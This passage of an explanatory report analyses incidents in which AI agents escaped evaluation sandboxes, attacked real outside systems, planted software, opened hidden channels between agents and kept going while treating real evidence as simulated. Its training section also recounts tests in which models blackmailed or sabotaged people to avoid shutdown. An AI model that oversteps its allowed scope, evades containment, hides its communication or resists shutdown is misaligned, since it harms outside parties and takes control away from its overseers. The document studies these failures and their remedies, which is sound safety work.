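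The model gave up its original plan only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet. With that statement included, it never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Mythos 5 was able to recognise real systems. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool response from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to be probably from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because nobody asked the model during the run whether the systems were real, and in 27% of its actions it didn't address the question. But in the remaining 72% it described the evidence as part of a simulation.

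One likely reason is that the model was influenced by its own previous steps. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. With one more turn in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three, in 40%. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Because of this effect, editing a transcript at a late point and resampling can only test whether a model will abandon a course of action it has already started.

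Anthropic's internal research model had stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never did when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. Anthropic also inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning. The model always stopped if the sentence described the situation as real, never stopped if it described a simulation, and stopped 14% of the time if it was neutral. The neutral sentence is the right baseline for the other two, because inserting any sentence may affect the result.

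Even at a rate of 5.5%, the model might have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also used the research model to test directly whether having no way to exit a blocked task helps to cause containment failures. It changed the instructions to offer a command for ending a broken task without penalty, then reran the incident from different points. When the rerun started as the model discovered that its target was gone, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When the rerun started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. The missing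 exit was therefore probably a root cause of this incident, and offering one early matters. The result is weaker evidence about Mythos 5, whose task was not obviously blocked.

### From operational failure to misalignment

These experiments explain why Anthropic changed its account of the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models' mistake about their surroundings was arguably reasonable. It also noted that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but warned that this was not a controlled comparison.

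If a mistaken belief fully explained the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. This worked fairly well for the research model, which always stopped when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real. It could not work for Opus 4.7, which had already correctly identified the company as real. Strong but inconclusive evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. The research model's decision to stop had looked encouraging in July but turned out to be unusual even for that model.

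By September, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm). The open internet connection is still a root cause, but it doesn't explain why the models carried on as they did once outside containment.

There is much less evidence on whether Mythos 5 was sincere. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had described its environment as simulated (19%), the translation indicated that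 the environment was real. Such tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. An investigator can still establish which evidence changes a model's actions without determining what the model believed.

### Putting other models in the same position

Replaying a transcript with a newer model may show whether a problem has gone away. Anthropic did this with nine models, starting at the points where three of the original models were about to do something harmful, and recorded whether each of the nine went ahead on its next turn.

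At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always declined to proceed, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself declined only about 23% of the time. The ranking was very different on the research model's transcript, where the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 declined about 85% of the time, Mythos 5.1 declined 75% of the time, and Opus 5 almost never declined. On the Opus 4.7 transcript, Mythos 5.1 declined about 82% of the time and Opus 5 a little under half the time.

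The original model came last or nearly last on each of its own transcripts. This is partly to be expected, since investigators chose transcripts in which that model had misbehaved. Another model will often look better at those points even if it is just as dangerous elsewhere. A fair comparison would also replay transcripts in which the newer models had misbehaved.

Replays are still an easy way to find out whether a newer model will continue a particular kind of attack. Opus 5 continued the attack in the research model's transcript almost every time, which is a clear warning. A good result is less informative, because the model only takes over another model's work for one turn. It might never have got into that situation itself, or it might misbehave several turns later.

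### Eight models in rebuilt scenarios

Anthropic built simulated scenarios and ran them from the beginning to measure how often models misbehave without another model's transcript influencing them. One was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. A second group of scenarios involved ordinary software, data and infrastructure work that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

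The models appear here in Anthropic's order, which runs roughly from older to newer.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
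| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is the only outlier in harmful actions, and there is no clear trend among the other models. The rate of escape attempts fell from 56% to 0%, with rises at Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5. The rise at Sonnet 4.6 is between two models with the same version number, so Mythos 5 is the only reversal from one version to the next.

Whether newer models are better depends on the behaviour and on which older models they are compared with. The two newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, average 32% for harmful actions, which is much better than Mythos 5's 82% but slightly worse than the 27% average of the four models listed before Mythos 5. The difference from those four is small enough to be chance. For escape attempts, the two newest models improve on both, averaging about 8%, against 59% for Mythos 5 and 52% for the earlier four.

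Anthropic emphasises the improvement since Mythos 5, which is real, but Mythos 5 is the most flattering baseline for harmful actions. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, although its own chart has Sonnet 4.6 higher. An investigator should choose which models to compare before seeing the results, and include both the model that failed and the last model from before the failure.

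A third measure ranks the models differently again. Anthropic used 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and scored each run from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than most of the older models, which scored between 4.5 and 5.9, but worse than Claude Mythos Preview at 2.4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Mythos 5 is not an outlier on this scale, so a high general level of biased reasoning cannot by itself explain why it did so much more harm than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7.

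All these results come from simulations, and the models often noticed. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model thought the whole environment was simulated, and in the other 24% it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. The suspicion of a simulation was correct in these tests, unlike in the real incidents, and Anthropic acknowledges that giveaways such as machine-sounding messages may have justified it.

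The harmful-action rates are hard to apply to real systems because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is in a simulation. A model that causes harm only when it correctly detects a simulation might be safe on the real internet, but Mythos 5 showed that a model can wrongly conclude it is in one. The rates could also understate the risk, since a model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than usual. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and they did less harm when they reached that conclusion, so their improvement doesn't come only from suspecting a simulation less often.

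The absolute rates are probably too high as well. An AI auditor ran the scenarios and adapted them to bring out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often models face an impossible task with unclear limits in ordinary use. But before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Even with inflated rates, a test of that combination would have been more useful than an accurate test of a different situation.

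### Looking for the cause in training

Experiments on a finished model can show what triggers a behaviour, but investigators have to examine how the developer trained the model to learn where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning in past training and evaluation runs, covering millions of attempts. It found that out-of-bounds probing, some of it rewarded, had increased during the training of the research model that led the Hugging Face intrusion.

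Cheating also became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, mostly in the form of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during one run, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents should not have shared, increased sharply. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful.

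An increase in a behaviour that was rewarded is good evidence that the models learned it, but it isn't proof. The models also became more capable during training, so they may have probed more because they were better at it. The search relied on written reasoning, so the count would also rise if the models merely became more explicit about what they were doing.

A stronger test is to change the training deliberately. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The simulated flaws were easy to exploit by design, so that the test measured willingness more than skill. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error range about 26% to 52%). None of the eight released models in the table did. Training that encourages reward hacking can therefore produce this kind of behaviour.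 That makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, although it doesn't show that OpenAI's model acquired the behaviour in the same way.

Anthropic was less successful in finding the origin of biased reasoning in Mythos 5. It found mild forms throughout training, most often when a model knew that it was breaking a rule but reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. The share of training attempts that showed the habit fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late on, though it should have risen if training had rewarded the habit. Opus 5 later behaved better even though its share started and ended at 2.7%, so the rate during training is evidently a poor guide to how a model will behave afterwards.

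A more specific suspected cause was a habit of excusing reckless or dishonest actions because a website or application was simulated. This occurred mainly in certain computer-use tasks, some of which were faulty and could not be solved. The websites in these tasks really were simulated. A model trained on many such tasks might learn to assume that anything unfamiliar is a simulation, which is close to what Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

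In the relevant groups of tasks, this behaviour appeared in about 0.65% of Mythos 5's attempts early in training, far more than in the other models Anthropic checked. Late in training, the rate had fallen to 0.14%, below Opus 5's 0.21%. The late rates therefore don't explain why Mythos 5 behaved worse, though early exposure might still have had a lasting effect.

Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason models differ in their escape attempts, and that leaving some alignment tasks out of Mythos 5's training contributed to that model's behaviour. To test the effect of the faulty computer-use tasks, Anthropic could train two copies of an early Mythos 5 checkpoint, one with the tasks and one without, and run both through the same scenarios. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported such a comparison for the alignment tasks but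 not for the computer-use tasks.

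## Searching for related flaws, with methods from vulnerability research

Once investigators know what caused a failure, they should look for the same cause elsewhere before it produces another failure. Security researchers call this variant hunting, and they do it partly because attackers do it too. An attacker can work out from a published fix what mistake the programmers made, and programmers have often made the same mistake in several places.

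### What a CVE records

A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many large software makers, including JFrog, assign the numbers for their own products. JFrog makes the package service that OpenAI's agents broke into, and its *Potential server-side request forgery in Artifactory Ansible repository handling* (2026) is a typical record. JFrog reserved the number, CVE-2026-65923, on 23 July and published the entry four days later. The record lists six ranges of affected versions, gives a severity score of 6.8 out of 10 and credits a finder at OpenAI.

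It also gives a weakness class, CWE-918. The CWE list is a separate catalogue of mistakes that programmers could make in any product, whereas each CVE identifies one flaw in one product. CWE-918 covers servers that a user can cause to send requests to places the user shouldn't be able to reach. This matters for containment because a sandboxed agent without internet access may be able to reach the internet through such a server.

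JFrog's advisory list has six entries of this class from last summer, four published on 27 July and two on 25 August. Most concern different package formats, which suggests that programmers repeated a mistake from one format to the next. JFrog doesn't call them variants, though, or say which ones OpenAI's agents used. In the newest release line, the version with the July fixes still had both of the flaws published in August.

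Someone who counts CVE numbers will see six separate problems here. Counting by CWE class groups too many flaws together. Of the 43 entries that JFrog published between 27 July and 28 August, 14 are classed as "missing authorization", which is too general to suggest where to look next. A useful search pattern is usually broader than a CVE and narrower than a CWE class.

### How often attackers return to known mistakes

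The best evidence on variants comes from Google's yearly reviews of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, began the reviews, and another Google team later took them over. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 (25%) were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 of 18 (50%) by mid-June 2022. Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, reported 17 of 41 (41%) for the whole of 2022.

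Subtracting the half-year count from the full-year count leaves about 8 variants among 23 zero-days (35%) for the rest of 2022. The 50% figure, which Beer (2022) repeated, was therefore somewhat high for the full year. With numbers this small, though, the two halves could easily differ by chance.

Deciding which cases to count is also partly a matter of judgement. Stone doubts that anyone exploited one of the six variants from 2020, a Firefox flaw. Leaving it out would reduce the share to 5 of 23 (22%). The reviews also cover only detected attacks. If defenders more readily recognise attacks that resemble earlier ones, the true share of variants is lower.

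There is no comparable figure for recent years. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days in 2025 and 78 in 2024, but doesn't say how many were variants. It reports that missing input checks and incomplete authorisation were common among the 21 flaws in security and networking products, so attackers still benefit from familiar kinds of mistake.

Many variants exist because the first fix was too narrow. Stone found that software makers often block only the path used in the example attack, and that some attackers had to change just a line or two of code to get a working attack again. Between December 2018 and January 2020, one group used the same method to exploit four flaws of the same type in Internet Explorer. Microsoft's September 2019 fix didn't even stop the example attack it was meant for. After fixing the fourth flaw, Microsoft had to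 fix a fifth in April 2020.

Attackers soon try again after being caught. Four of the zero-days in Stone's half-year count were variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited in 2021, even though the software makers knew those flaws were dangerous and had strong reason to fix them thoroughly.

### The search, step by step

The first step is to understand why the flaw was possible. In 2014, the developers of FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, fixed a flaw in its handling of images by adding a size check. But the program ran the check only after shortening the numbers it was supposed to check. In 2020, attackers exploited a second flaw in the same function. According to Stone, checking the original numbers at the start would have prevented both flaws.

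Next, the investigator states the flaw as a general pattern, leaving out details specific to the first case. For the name mix-up in Irregular's exercise, "this company's name is taken" becomes "an exercise contains a name or address that an outsider could own." A program can search for that pattern by extracting every name from every exercise and checking whether anyone has registered it.

The search should cover code and configuration. Researchers use text searches, programs that query the structure of code, and fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for crashes. Stone also recommends finding out why existing fuzzers missed the original flaw, since they will probably miss related flaws for the same reason.

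Copies of flawed software are easy to overlook. Apple and Microsoft each took over a version of Adobe's font software more than 20 years ago and maintained it separately. A researcher reported a flaw in Microsoft's version in 2014, and six years later attackers exploited a very similar flaw in Apple's. AI developers should also search duplicate services, older test environments and those run by evaluation partners. OpenAI, for example, had a second copy of its package service, which agents also used as a message board.

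Several reports about one component are a reason to examine all of it. In August and September 2019, two researchers independently reported similar flaws in the part of Chrome for Android that handles protected media. By April 2020, attackers were reportedly exploiting a third. Stone concedes that one of the earlier flaws may not count as a variant, but argues that it was at least an early sign the component needed a closer look.

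Investigators must then confirm each hit, because many will be harmless. A risky function may be unreachable from the sandbox, or another control may block it. The most direct check is to try the function in an isolated copy of the environment, with the same credentials an agent would have. If the attempt fails, the investigator should record why, because a later change could remove the obstacle. OpenAI notes that gaps often open through a combination of seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

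The repair should then cover the whole pattern. Stone calls a fix correct if it ends all exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if it covers every place that needs it. A fix can fall short of either standard or introduce a new problem. Chrome's developers once wrote a fix that relied on a certain value staying the same, but a program could change it midway. Their second fix was more cautious but introduced another vulnerability. Stone therefore encourages software makers to let whoever reported a flaw review the planned fix before release.

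Someone also has to install the fix. When Beer wrote about a set of flaws in a widely used graphics chip, the chip's designer had already fixed them, but phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and Google itself were still vulnerable. AI developers have the same problem. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw to take over the machine hosting the package service.

Publishing a fix makes installing it more urgent. JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in the package service on 28 August. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes that attackers were reportedly exploiting it, and that a US government agency added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws five days after disclosure.

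The last step is to add a test that fails if the flaw comes back. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser. WebKit's developers fixed it completely in 2013 but accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by early 2022. For containment, a suitable test would run inside a sandbox after every change to the network, try to reach a forbidden address and raise an alarm if it succeeded. OpenAI is adding automated probes like this to its research environment.

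### Log4j and runc

In December 2021, the developers of Log4j needed several attempts to fix a flaw. Log4j is a free library that a vast number of programs use to write log files. It treated some of the text it recorded as instructions, so an outsider could take over a server by getting it to log the right text. The first fix, version 2.15.0, restricted the feature responsible. Within days, researchers found that the restriction failed in some configurations. Version 2.16.0 then removed the code that interpreted logged messages and turned off the related outside lookups by default.

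Two more versions followed, making four in less than three weeks. One fixed a flaw that let attackers crash programs, and the other fixed a flaw that attackers could exploit only if they controlled Log4j's settings. These last two flaws were much less serious than the first, probably because the second fix had removed the dangerous feature instead of trying to make it safe. The incomplete first fix was still worth releasing, because attacks had already begun and it protected most users, but it would have been a mistake to treat the problem as solved.

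The history of runc is closer to AI containment. Docker and many other systems use runc to start containers, isolated environments that share the core of the host machine's operating system. In 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious container overwrite runc itself and take over the host. Another flaw, disclosed in January 2024, could leave a container with access to the host's files. Three more followed in November 2025, all involving inadequate checks while runc was setting up a container.

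Not all of these flaws are strictly variants, since the 2019 and 2024 flaws came from different programming errors. But runc's maintainers described one of the 2025 flaws as a more sophisticated variant of another 2019 flaw, whose fix had been limited. Each flaw also arose while a program with power over the host was handling something that an untrusted container could influence. Fixing one error at a time doesn't change that arrangement. Putting each container inside a virtual machine gives better protection, because an escape from the container then doesn't lead straight to the host. OpenAI required this for the affected research workloads on 20 July.

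### AI systems as flaw hunters

AI systems now do much of this searching, and looking for variants was one of their first successes. In 2024, Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind gave their AI agent, Big Sleep, recent changes to SQLite, a very widely used database program, and asked it to look for similar problems that remained. It found a memory error that fuzzing had missed, and SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release.

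In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In one project, the model read the change history, noticed a fix that added a missing check, and found another place that still lacked the check. This is classic variant hunting, and a model can do it across far more code than a human team could read.

The package service shows how much such searches may turn up. JFrog's list contains 20 entries from December 2021 to January 2026, and then 43 from about a month last summer. Most of those flaws were presumably there already, and the count rose because people and models began looking hard. At least two of the records credit OpenAI staff, including JFrog's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026), but the credits don't show how many of the 43 flaws a model found.

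Some of the searching was unintentional. The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion found several unknown flaws in the service on their own. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing behind that chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on a single chip. Only part of that time went into finding flaws, but if a defender runs a model over the same software for an afternoon and finds nothing, that is still weak evidence that the software is secure.

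OpenAI has used its own models to look for vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure, and is working towards continuous testing in which agents attack its research environments. It had already begun this work when a model found a gap in the network filtering on 20 September. Either the search missed the gap, which would cast doubt on the search, or a later change created it, which would be a reason to search continuously.

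### OpenAI's July fix, described three ways

OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July is a good test of how much the description of a flaw matters. The narrowest description is "this request path", the route through which agents obtained administrator credentials in June. A broader description, by weakness class, is "users can make this service contact outside addresses". The broadest is "a shared service that can reach outside".

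The table shows whether each description would have led a searcher to the routes and methods that agents used later.

| What agents did later | "This request path" | "Users can make this service contact outside addresses" | "A shared service that can reach outside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July: reached the internet through the rebuilt service | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 July: built a new message board in the service | No | No | Yes |
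| 9 July: obtained year-long credentials from the service by another route | Only if the search covered every route to the same function | No | Yes |
| 9 July: took over the virtual machine hosting their sandbox | No | No | No |
| From 9 July: planted their own software in the service under a trusted name | No | No | Yes |
| 13 July: took control of the service through another unknown flaw | No | No | Yes |
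| 19 July: took over the machine hosting the service | No | No | Yes, because they started from the service |
| 20 September: used a gap in the network filtering | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the last column means that the broad description leads a searcher to the service, not that the searcher would have found each flaw. A developer who removes or isolates the service doesn't need to know every flaw in it, which is a great advantage when the software turns out to have dozens.

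The narrow repair worked as designed. Agents later tried to turn the year-long credentials into administrator access and failed. In Stone's terms, the fix may well have been correct for the June flaw, but it wasn't comprehensive.

The planted software was potentially one of the more serious developments. According to OpenAI, an agent tried to get the machine it was supposed to attack to run a version of the software that the agent controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. But the same method could have spread one agent's code to other machines that trusted the service. Someone searching for ways onto the internet wouldn't have looked for that kind of spread.

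A broad search would also have found a second service, a web cache that gave some of OpenAI's research workloads limited web access by fetching pages for them. On 26 May, agents used it to set up their own relay on Hugging Face's platform, through which they could send further requests. OpenAI doesn't mention the web cache in its account of the July repair, and it removed the private links to the cache only on 20 July.

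By 5 July, OpenAI's teams had between them seen agents misuse the package service through at least two different flaws. That was enough reason to suspect the whole service, although the right description is easy to choose in hindsight.

Broad descriptions also have drawbacks. OpenAI couldn't remove the service without providing another source of software or giving up some research. A description such as "anything an agent can reach" would produce a list too long to check. Even the broadest description in the table doesn't cover the virtual machine or the September gap, so a developer needs separate searches for weak isolation and faulty network rules.

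There was also pressure to act fast. JFrog argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. Stone warns that quick protection can conflict with a comprehensive fix. What happened in July supports Stone's view, since agents soon got out through the quickly rebuilt service. A quick, narrow fix is a sensible first step as long as the tests stay off until the broader search is finished.

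### Where the comparison breaks down

Variant hunting suits infrastructure because people can read the software and settings, get the same result each time they repeat a search, and locate each confirmed flaw. Nobody can search a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for a learned tendency, such as looking for another way out when a tool fails, and list every place where it occurs. Tests for the tendency measure how often the behaviour occurs in a particular simulation, and finding zero cases doesn't prove that the tendency has gone.

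Developers can still use some of the method indirectly, by searching training tasks, which are software, for faults that reward bad habits. Removing a habit that a model has already learned may require further training.

A developer can also look for places where a habit could do harm. The improvised channels that OpenAI found in past training sometimes began with notes that agents had left in shared systems as memory or as a test. Other agents found these notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began to collaborate. Messages could take unusual forms, including text hidden in web addresses, so a search for one format would miss others. It is better to search for any place where one agent can write and another can read, because the developer can find these places by examining the infrastructure, without knowing what the next model will do there.

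The comparison also fails because OpenAI's agents could find and exploit new flaws quickly. Project Zero aims to force attackers to start from scratch each time, by finding a new flaw and developing a new way to exploit it. This works against human attackers because starting again is slow and expensive. OpenAI's agents exploited four previously unknown flaws in the package service in the 17 days from 26 June to 13 July, so closing all the variants of one flaw might have gained OpenAI only a few days. The agents would probably have taken longer to get past a service that people had searched more thoroughly beforehand, but nobody knows how much longer.

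The results of a search also go out of date when a more capable model arrives, because it may find routes that its predecessor couldn't. Developers therefore need to repeat the search with the strongest model they have. That model may be the one they are trying to contain, so the search should run in a copy of the environment with no real credentials or outside connections.

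## Choosing remedies that still work on the next model

An investigation usually turns up more possible repairs than an organisation can make at once, and some of them will stop working when a new model arrives. Hospitals have a similar problem after an accident. *RCA2*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide to accident reviews, ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed the ranking in 2001 and modelled it on one that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

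### From hospital repairs to AI repairs

Stronger actions change the surroundings, for example by using tubes with fittings that connect only the correct way. Intermediate actions, such as using a checklist or having a second nurse calculate a dose independently, make an error less likely but still depend on people. Warnings, new policies and ordinary training are weaker.

IHI ranks training so low because retraining the person who made an error does nothing for the next person in the same position, and wider training wears off as staff leave and memories fade. Weaker actions are often necessary, but IHI wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Weaker actions were the most common recommendations in the hospital reviews that Kellogg and colleagues studied.

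The table applies IHI's criterion to the main remedies for containment failures.

| Remedy | Rank | Does it carry over to the next model? | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove outside connections | Stronger | Yes, until someone changes the network | Check the connection before every test |
| Isolate or replace shared services | Stronger | Yes, but a more capable model may find new flaws | Attack the service with the new model |
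| Repair impossible tasks | Stronger, for each task repaired | Only where the developer reuses the task | Check every new or changed task |
| Monitor runs live | Intermediate if the monitor stops the run, weaker if it only raises an alarm | The software does, but its accuracy may not | Test it on the new model's transcripts |
| State the scope in the prompt | Weaker | The wording does, but its effect may not | Measure how well the new model complies |
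| Alignment training | Weaker, if it counts as training | Only if the new model builds on the trained one, and not reliably even then | Repeat the training and test the result |

Removing the outside connection works regardless of what a model has learned. Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run them without internet access by default, store the model's access keys outside the sandbox, and check the configuration before every evaluation. The check matters most for preventing repeats, because two of Anthropic's models got out through the same open path months apart.

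A strong remedy doesn't help in environments it doesn't cover. IHI counts tangible involvement by leaders among the stronger actions, and Anthropic had plenty of that before the summer. In April it put a company-wide security effort ahead of other work, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old jobs. But Anthropic admits this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where all four of its incidents happened.

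For shared services, OpenAI's removal of the package service on 20 July ranks well above its narrow repair two weeks earlier, because only the removal eliminated the hazard. OpenAI now plans to isolate, restrict or replace every service that its high-risk workloads can reach. It is also adding two independent layers of network controls around those workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, so that a single failure doesn't open a path outside.

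Repairing an impossible task removes the hazard only from that task. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, so even a thorough clean-up would soon have been out of date. The company now requires every repaired environment to pass a new review before it enters another training run, and asks partners to confirm that a challenge can be solved in principle. Impossible tasks are still useful if developers make them impossible on purpose and reward the model for stopping.

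### Where the ranking misleads

Agents look for ways around a barrier, unlike a hazard that a hospital fixes with a handrail, so a technical control can become less effective when a more capable model arrives, even if nobody changes the control. Anthropic therefore asks partners to have the model under test probe its own sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model does this under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

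The ranking is also too pessimistic about training. A trained nurse is one person who may forget the training or leave, whereas training a model changes the weights that every copy uses, and the copies don't forget between runs. But when the developer replaces the model, the effect is like the staff turnover that IHI worries about, except that every copy is replaced at once. Training may also teach a model to pass a particular test without changing its behaviour elsewhere, a problem with no close parallel in a hospital.

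Reminders in a prompt can affect a model much more than reminders affect people. In Anthropic's reruns, a note from the operator was enough to stop Opus 4.7. But the effect may not last. Mythos 5 usually carried on when it had been reminded of the scope three turns earlier, so in a run of 1,800 actions, a prompt written once at the start is a poor substitute for closing the connection.

The wording matters too. Anthropic tells partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open by mistake. The statement would then be false, and a model that had been told it was offline would have reason to conclude that whatever it reached was a simulation.

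### The training decision behind Mythos 5

Some alignment training teaches a model when to stop. The developer takes an ordinary task, makes the task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had early versions of a few such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but doubted their quality. It had little evidence that the tasks would help, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

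Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these tasks and one without. The version without them also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests used at the time, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. The scores were generally comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's. Employees found the version without the tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

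In September Anthropic said it was reasonably confident that removing the tasks had been a mistake. It no longer believes the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness, and it thinks removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. It also says it won't accept this sort of compromise as it trains more powerful models.

The decision is understandable, since the gain in usability was easier to see than the loss in safety. But a difference within the normal variation doesn't show that two versions are equally safe, because the test may be too imprecise to tell them apart. Weighing safety fairly against what employees preferred would have required more safety runs, or tests closer to the behaviour the tasks were meant to teach.

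Anthropic later tested the effect of training on more alignment tasks. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that received more of these tasks, both trained from the same checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning. On the biased-reasoning scale, where lower is better, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with more alignment tasks 2.8.

The result supports Anthropic's change of mind, with some caveats. The released model improved by 1.1 points without the extra tasks, nearly half of the other version's 2.4-point gain. The extra tasks also came from a broader set than the few early ones Anthropic had left out, so the unreleased version of Mythos 5 might not have scored as well as 2.8. If the penalty for clarifying questions applied only to the released model, it could explain part of the gap, since a model that learns not to ask may be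 more likely to assume it has permission.

The biased-reasoning scores come from simulations and an AI grader, and they measure reasoning, not harm. Claude Opus 5 scores well but still caused severe harm in nearly a third of its simulated capture-the-flag runs. A developer that relied on these scores alone would think the problem was closer to being solved than it is.

### Training on the incident itself

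After an incident, an obvious remedy is to create thousands of similar situations and train the model to behave well in them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt at this on an earlier problem. In fictional tests, some Claude models had blackmailed engineers, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes, for instance to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training for that generation, Claude 4, had consisted of chats without tool use. That training had worked for models that people mainly talked to, but it was no longer enough when the models began to act as agents.

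The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test cut misalignment on the test from 22% to 1% but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

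Training worked better when the material looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself is never tempted. Training on them produced the same improvement with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the resulting model did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's audit. In another experiment, documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

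Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI during midtraining, a stage before the model learns to reason at length. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice between aligned and misaligned documents made no substantial difference. OpenAI presents these as early results for one model, and its documents were different from Anthropic's, so the results don't refute Kutasov and colleagues, but they do show that a developer can't assume an early improvement will last through the rest of training.

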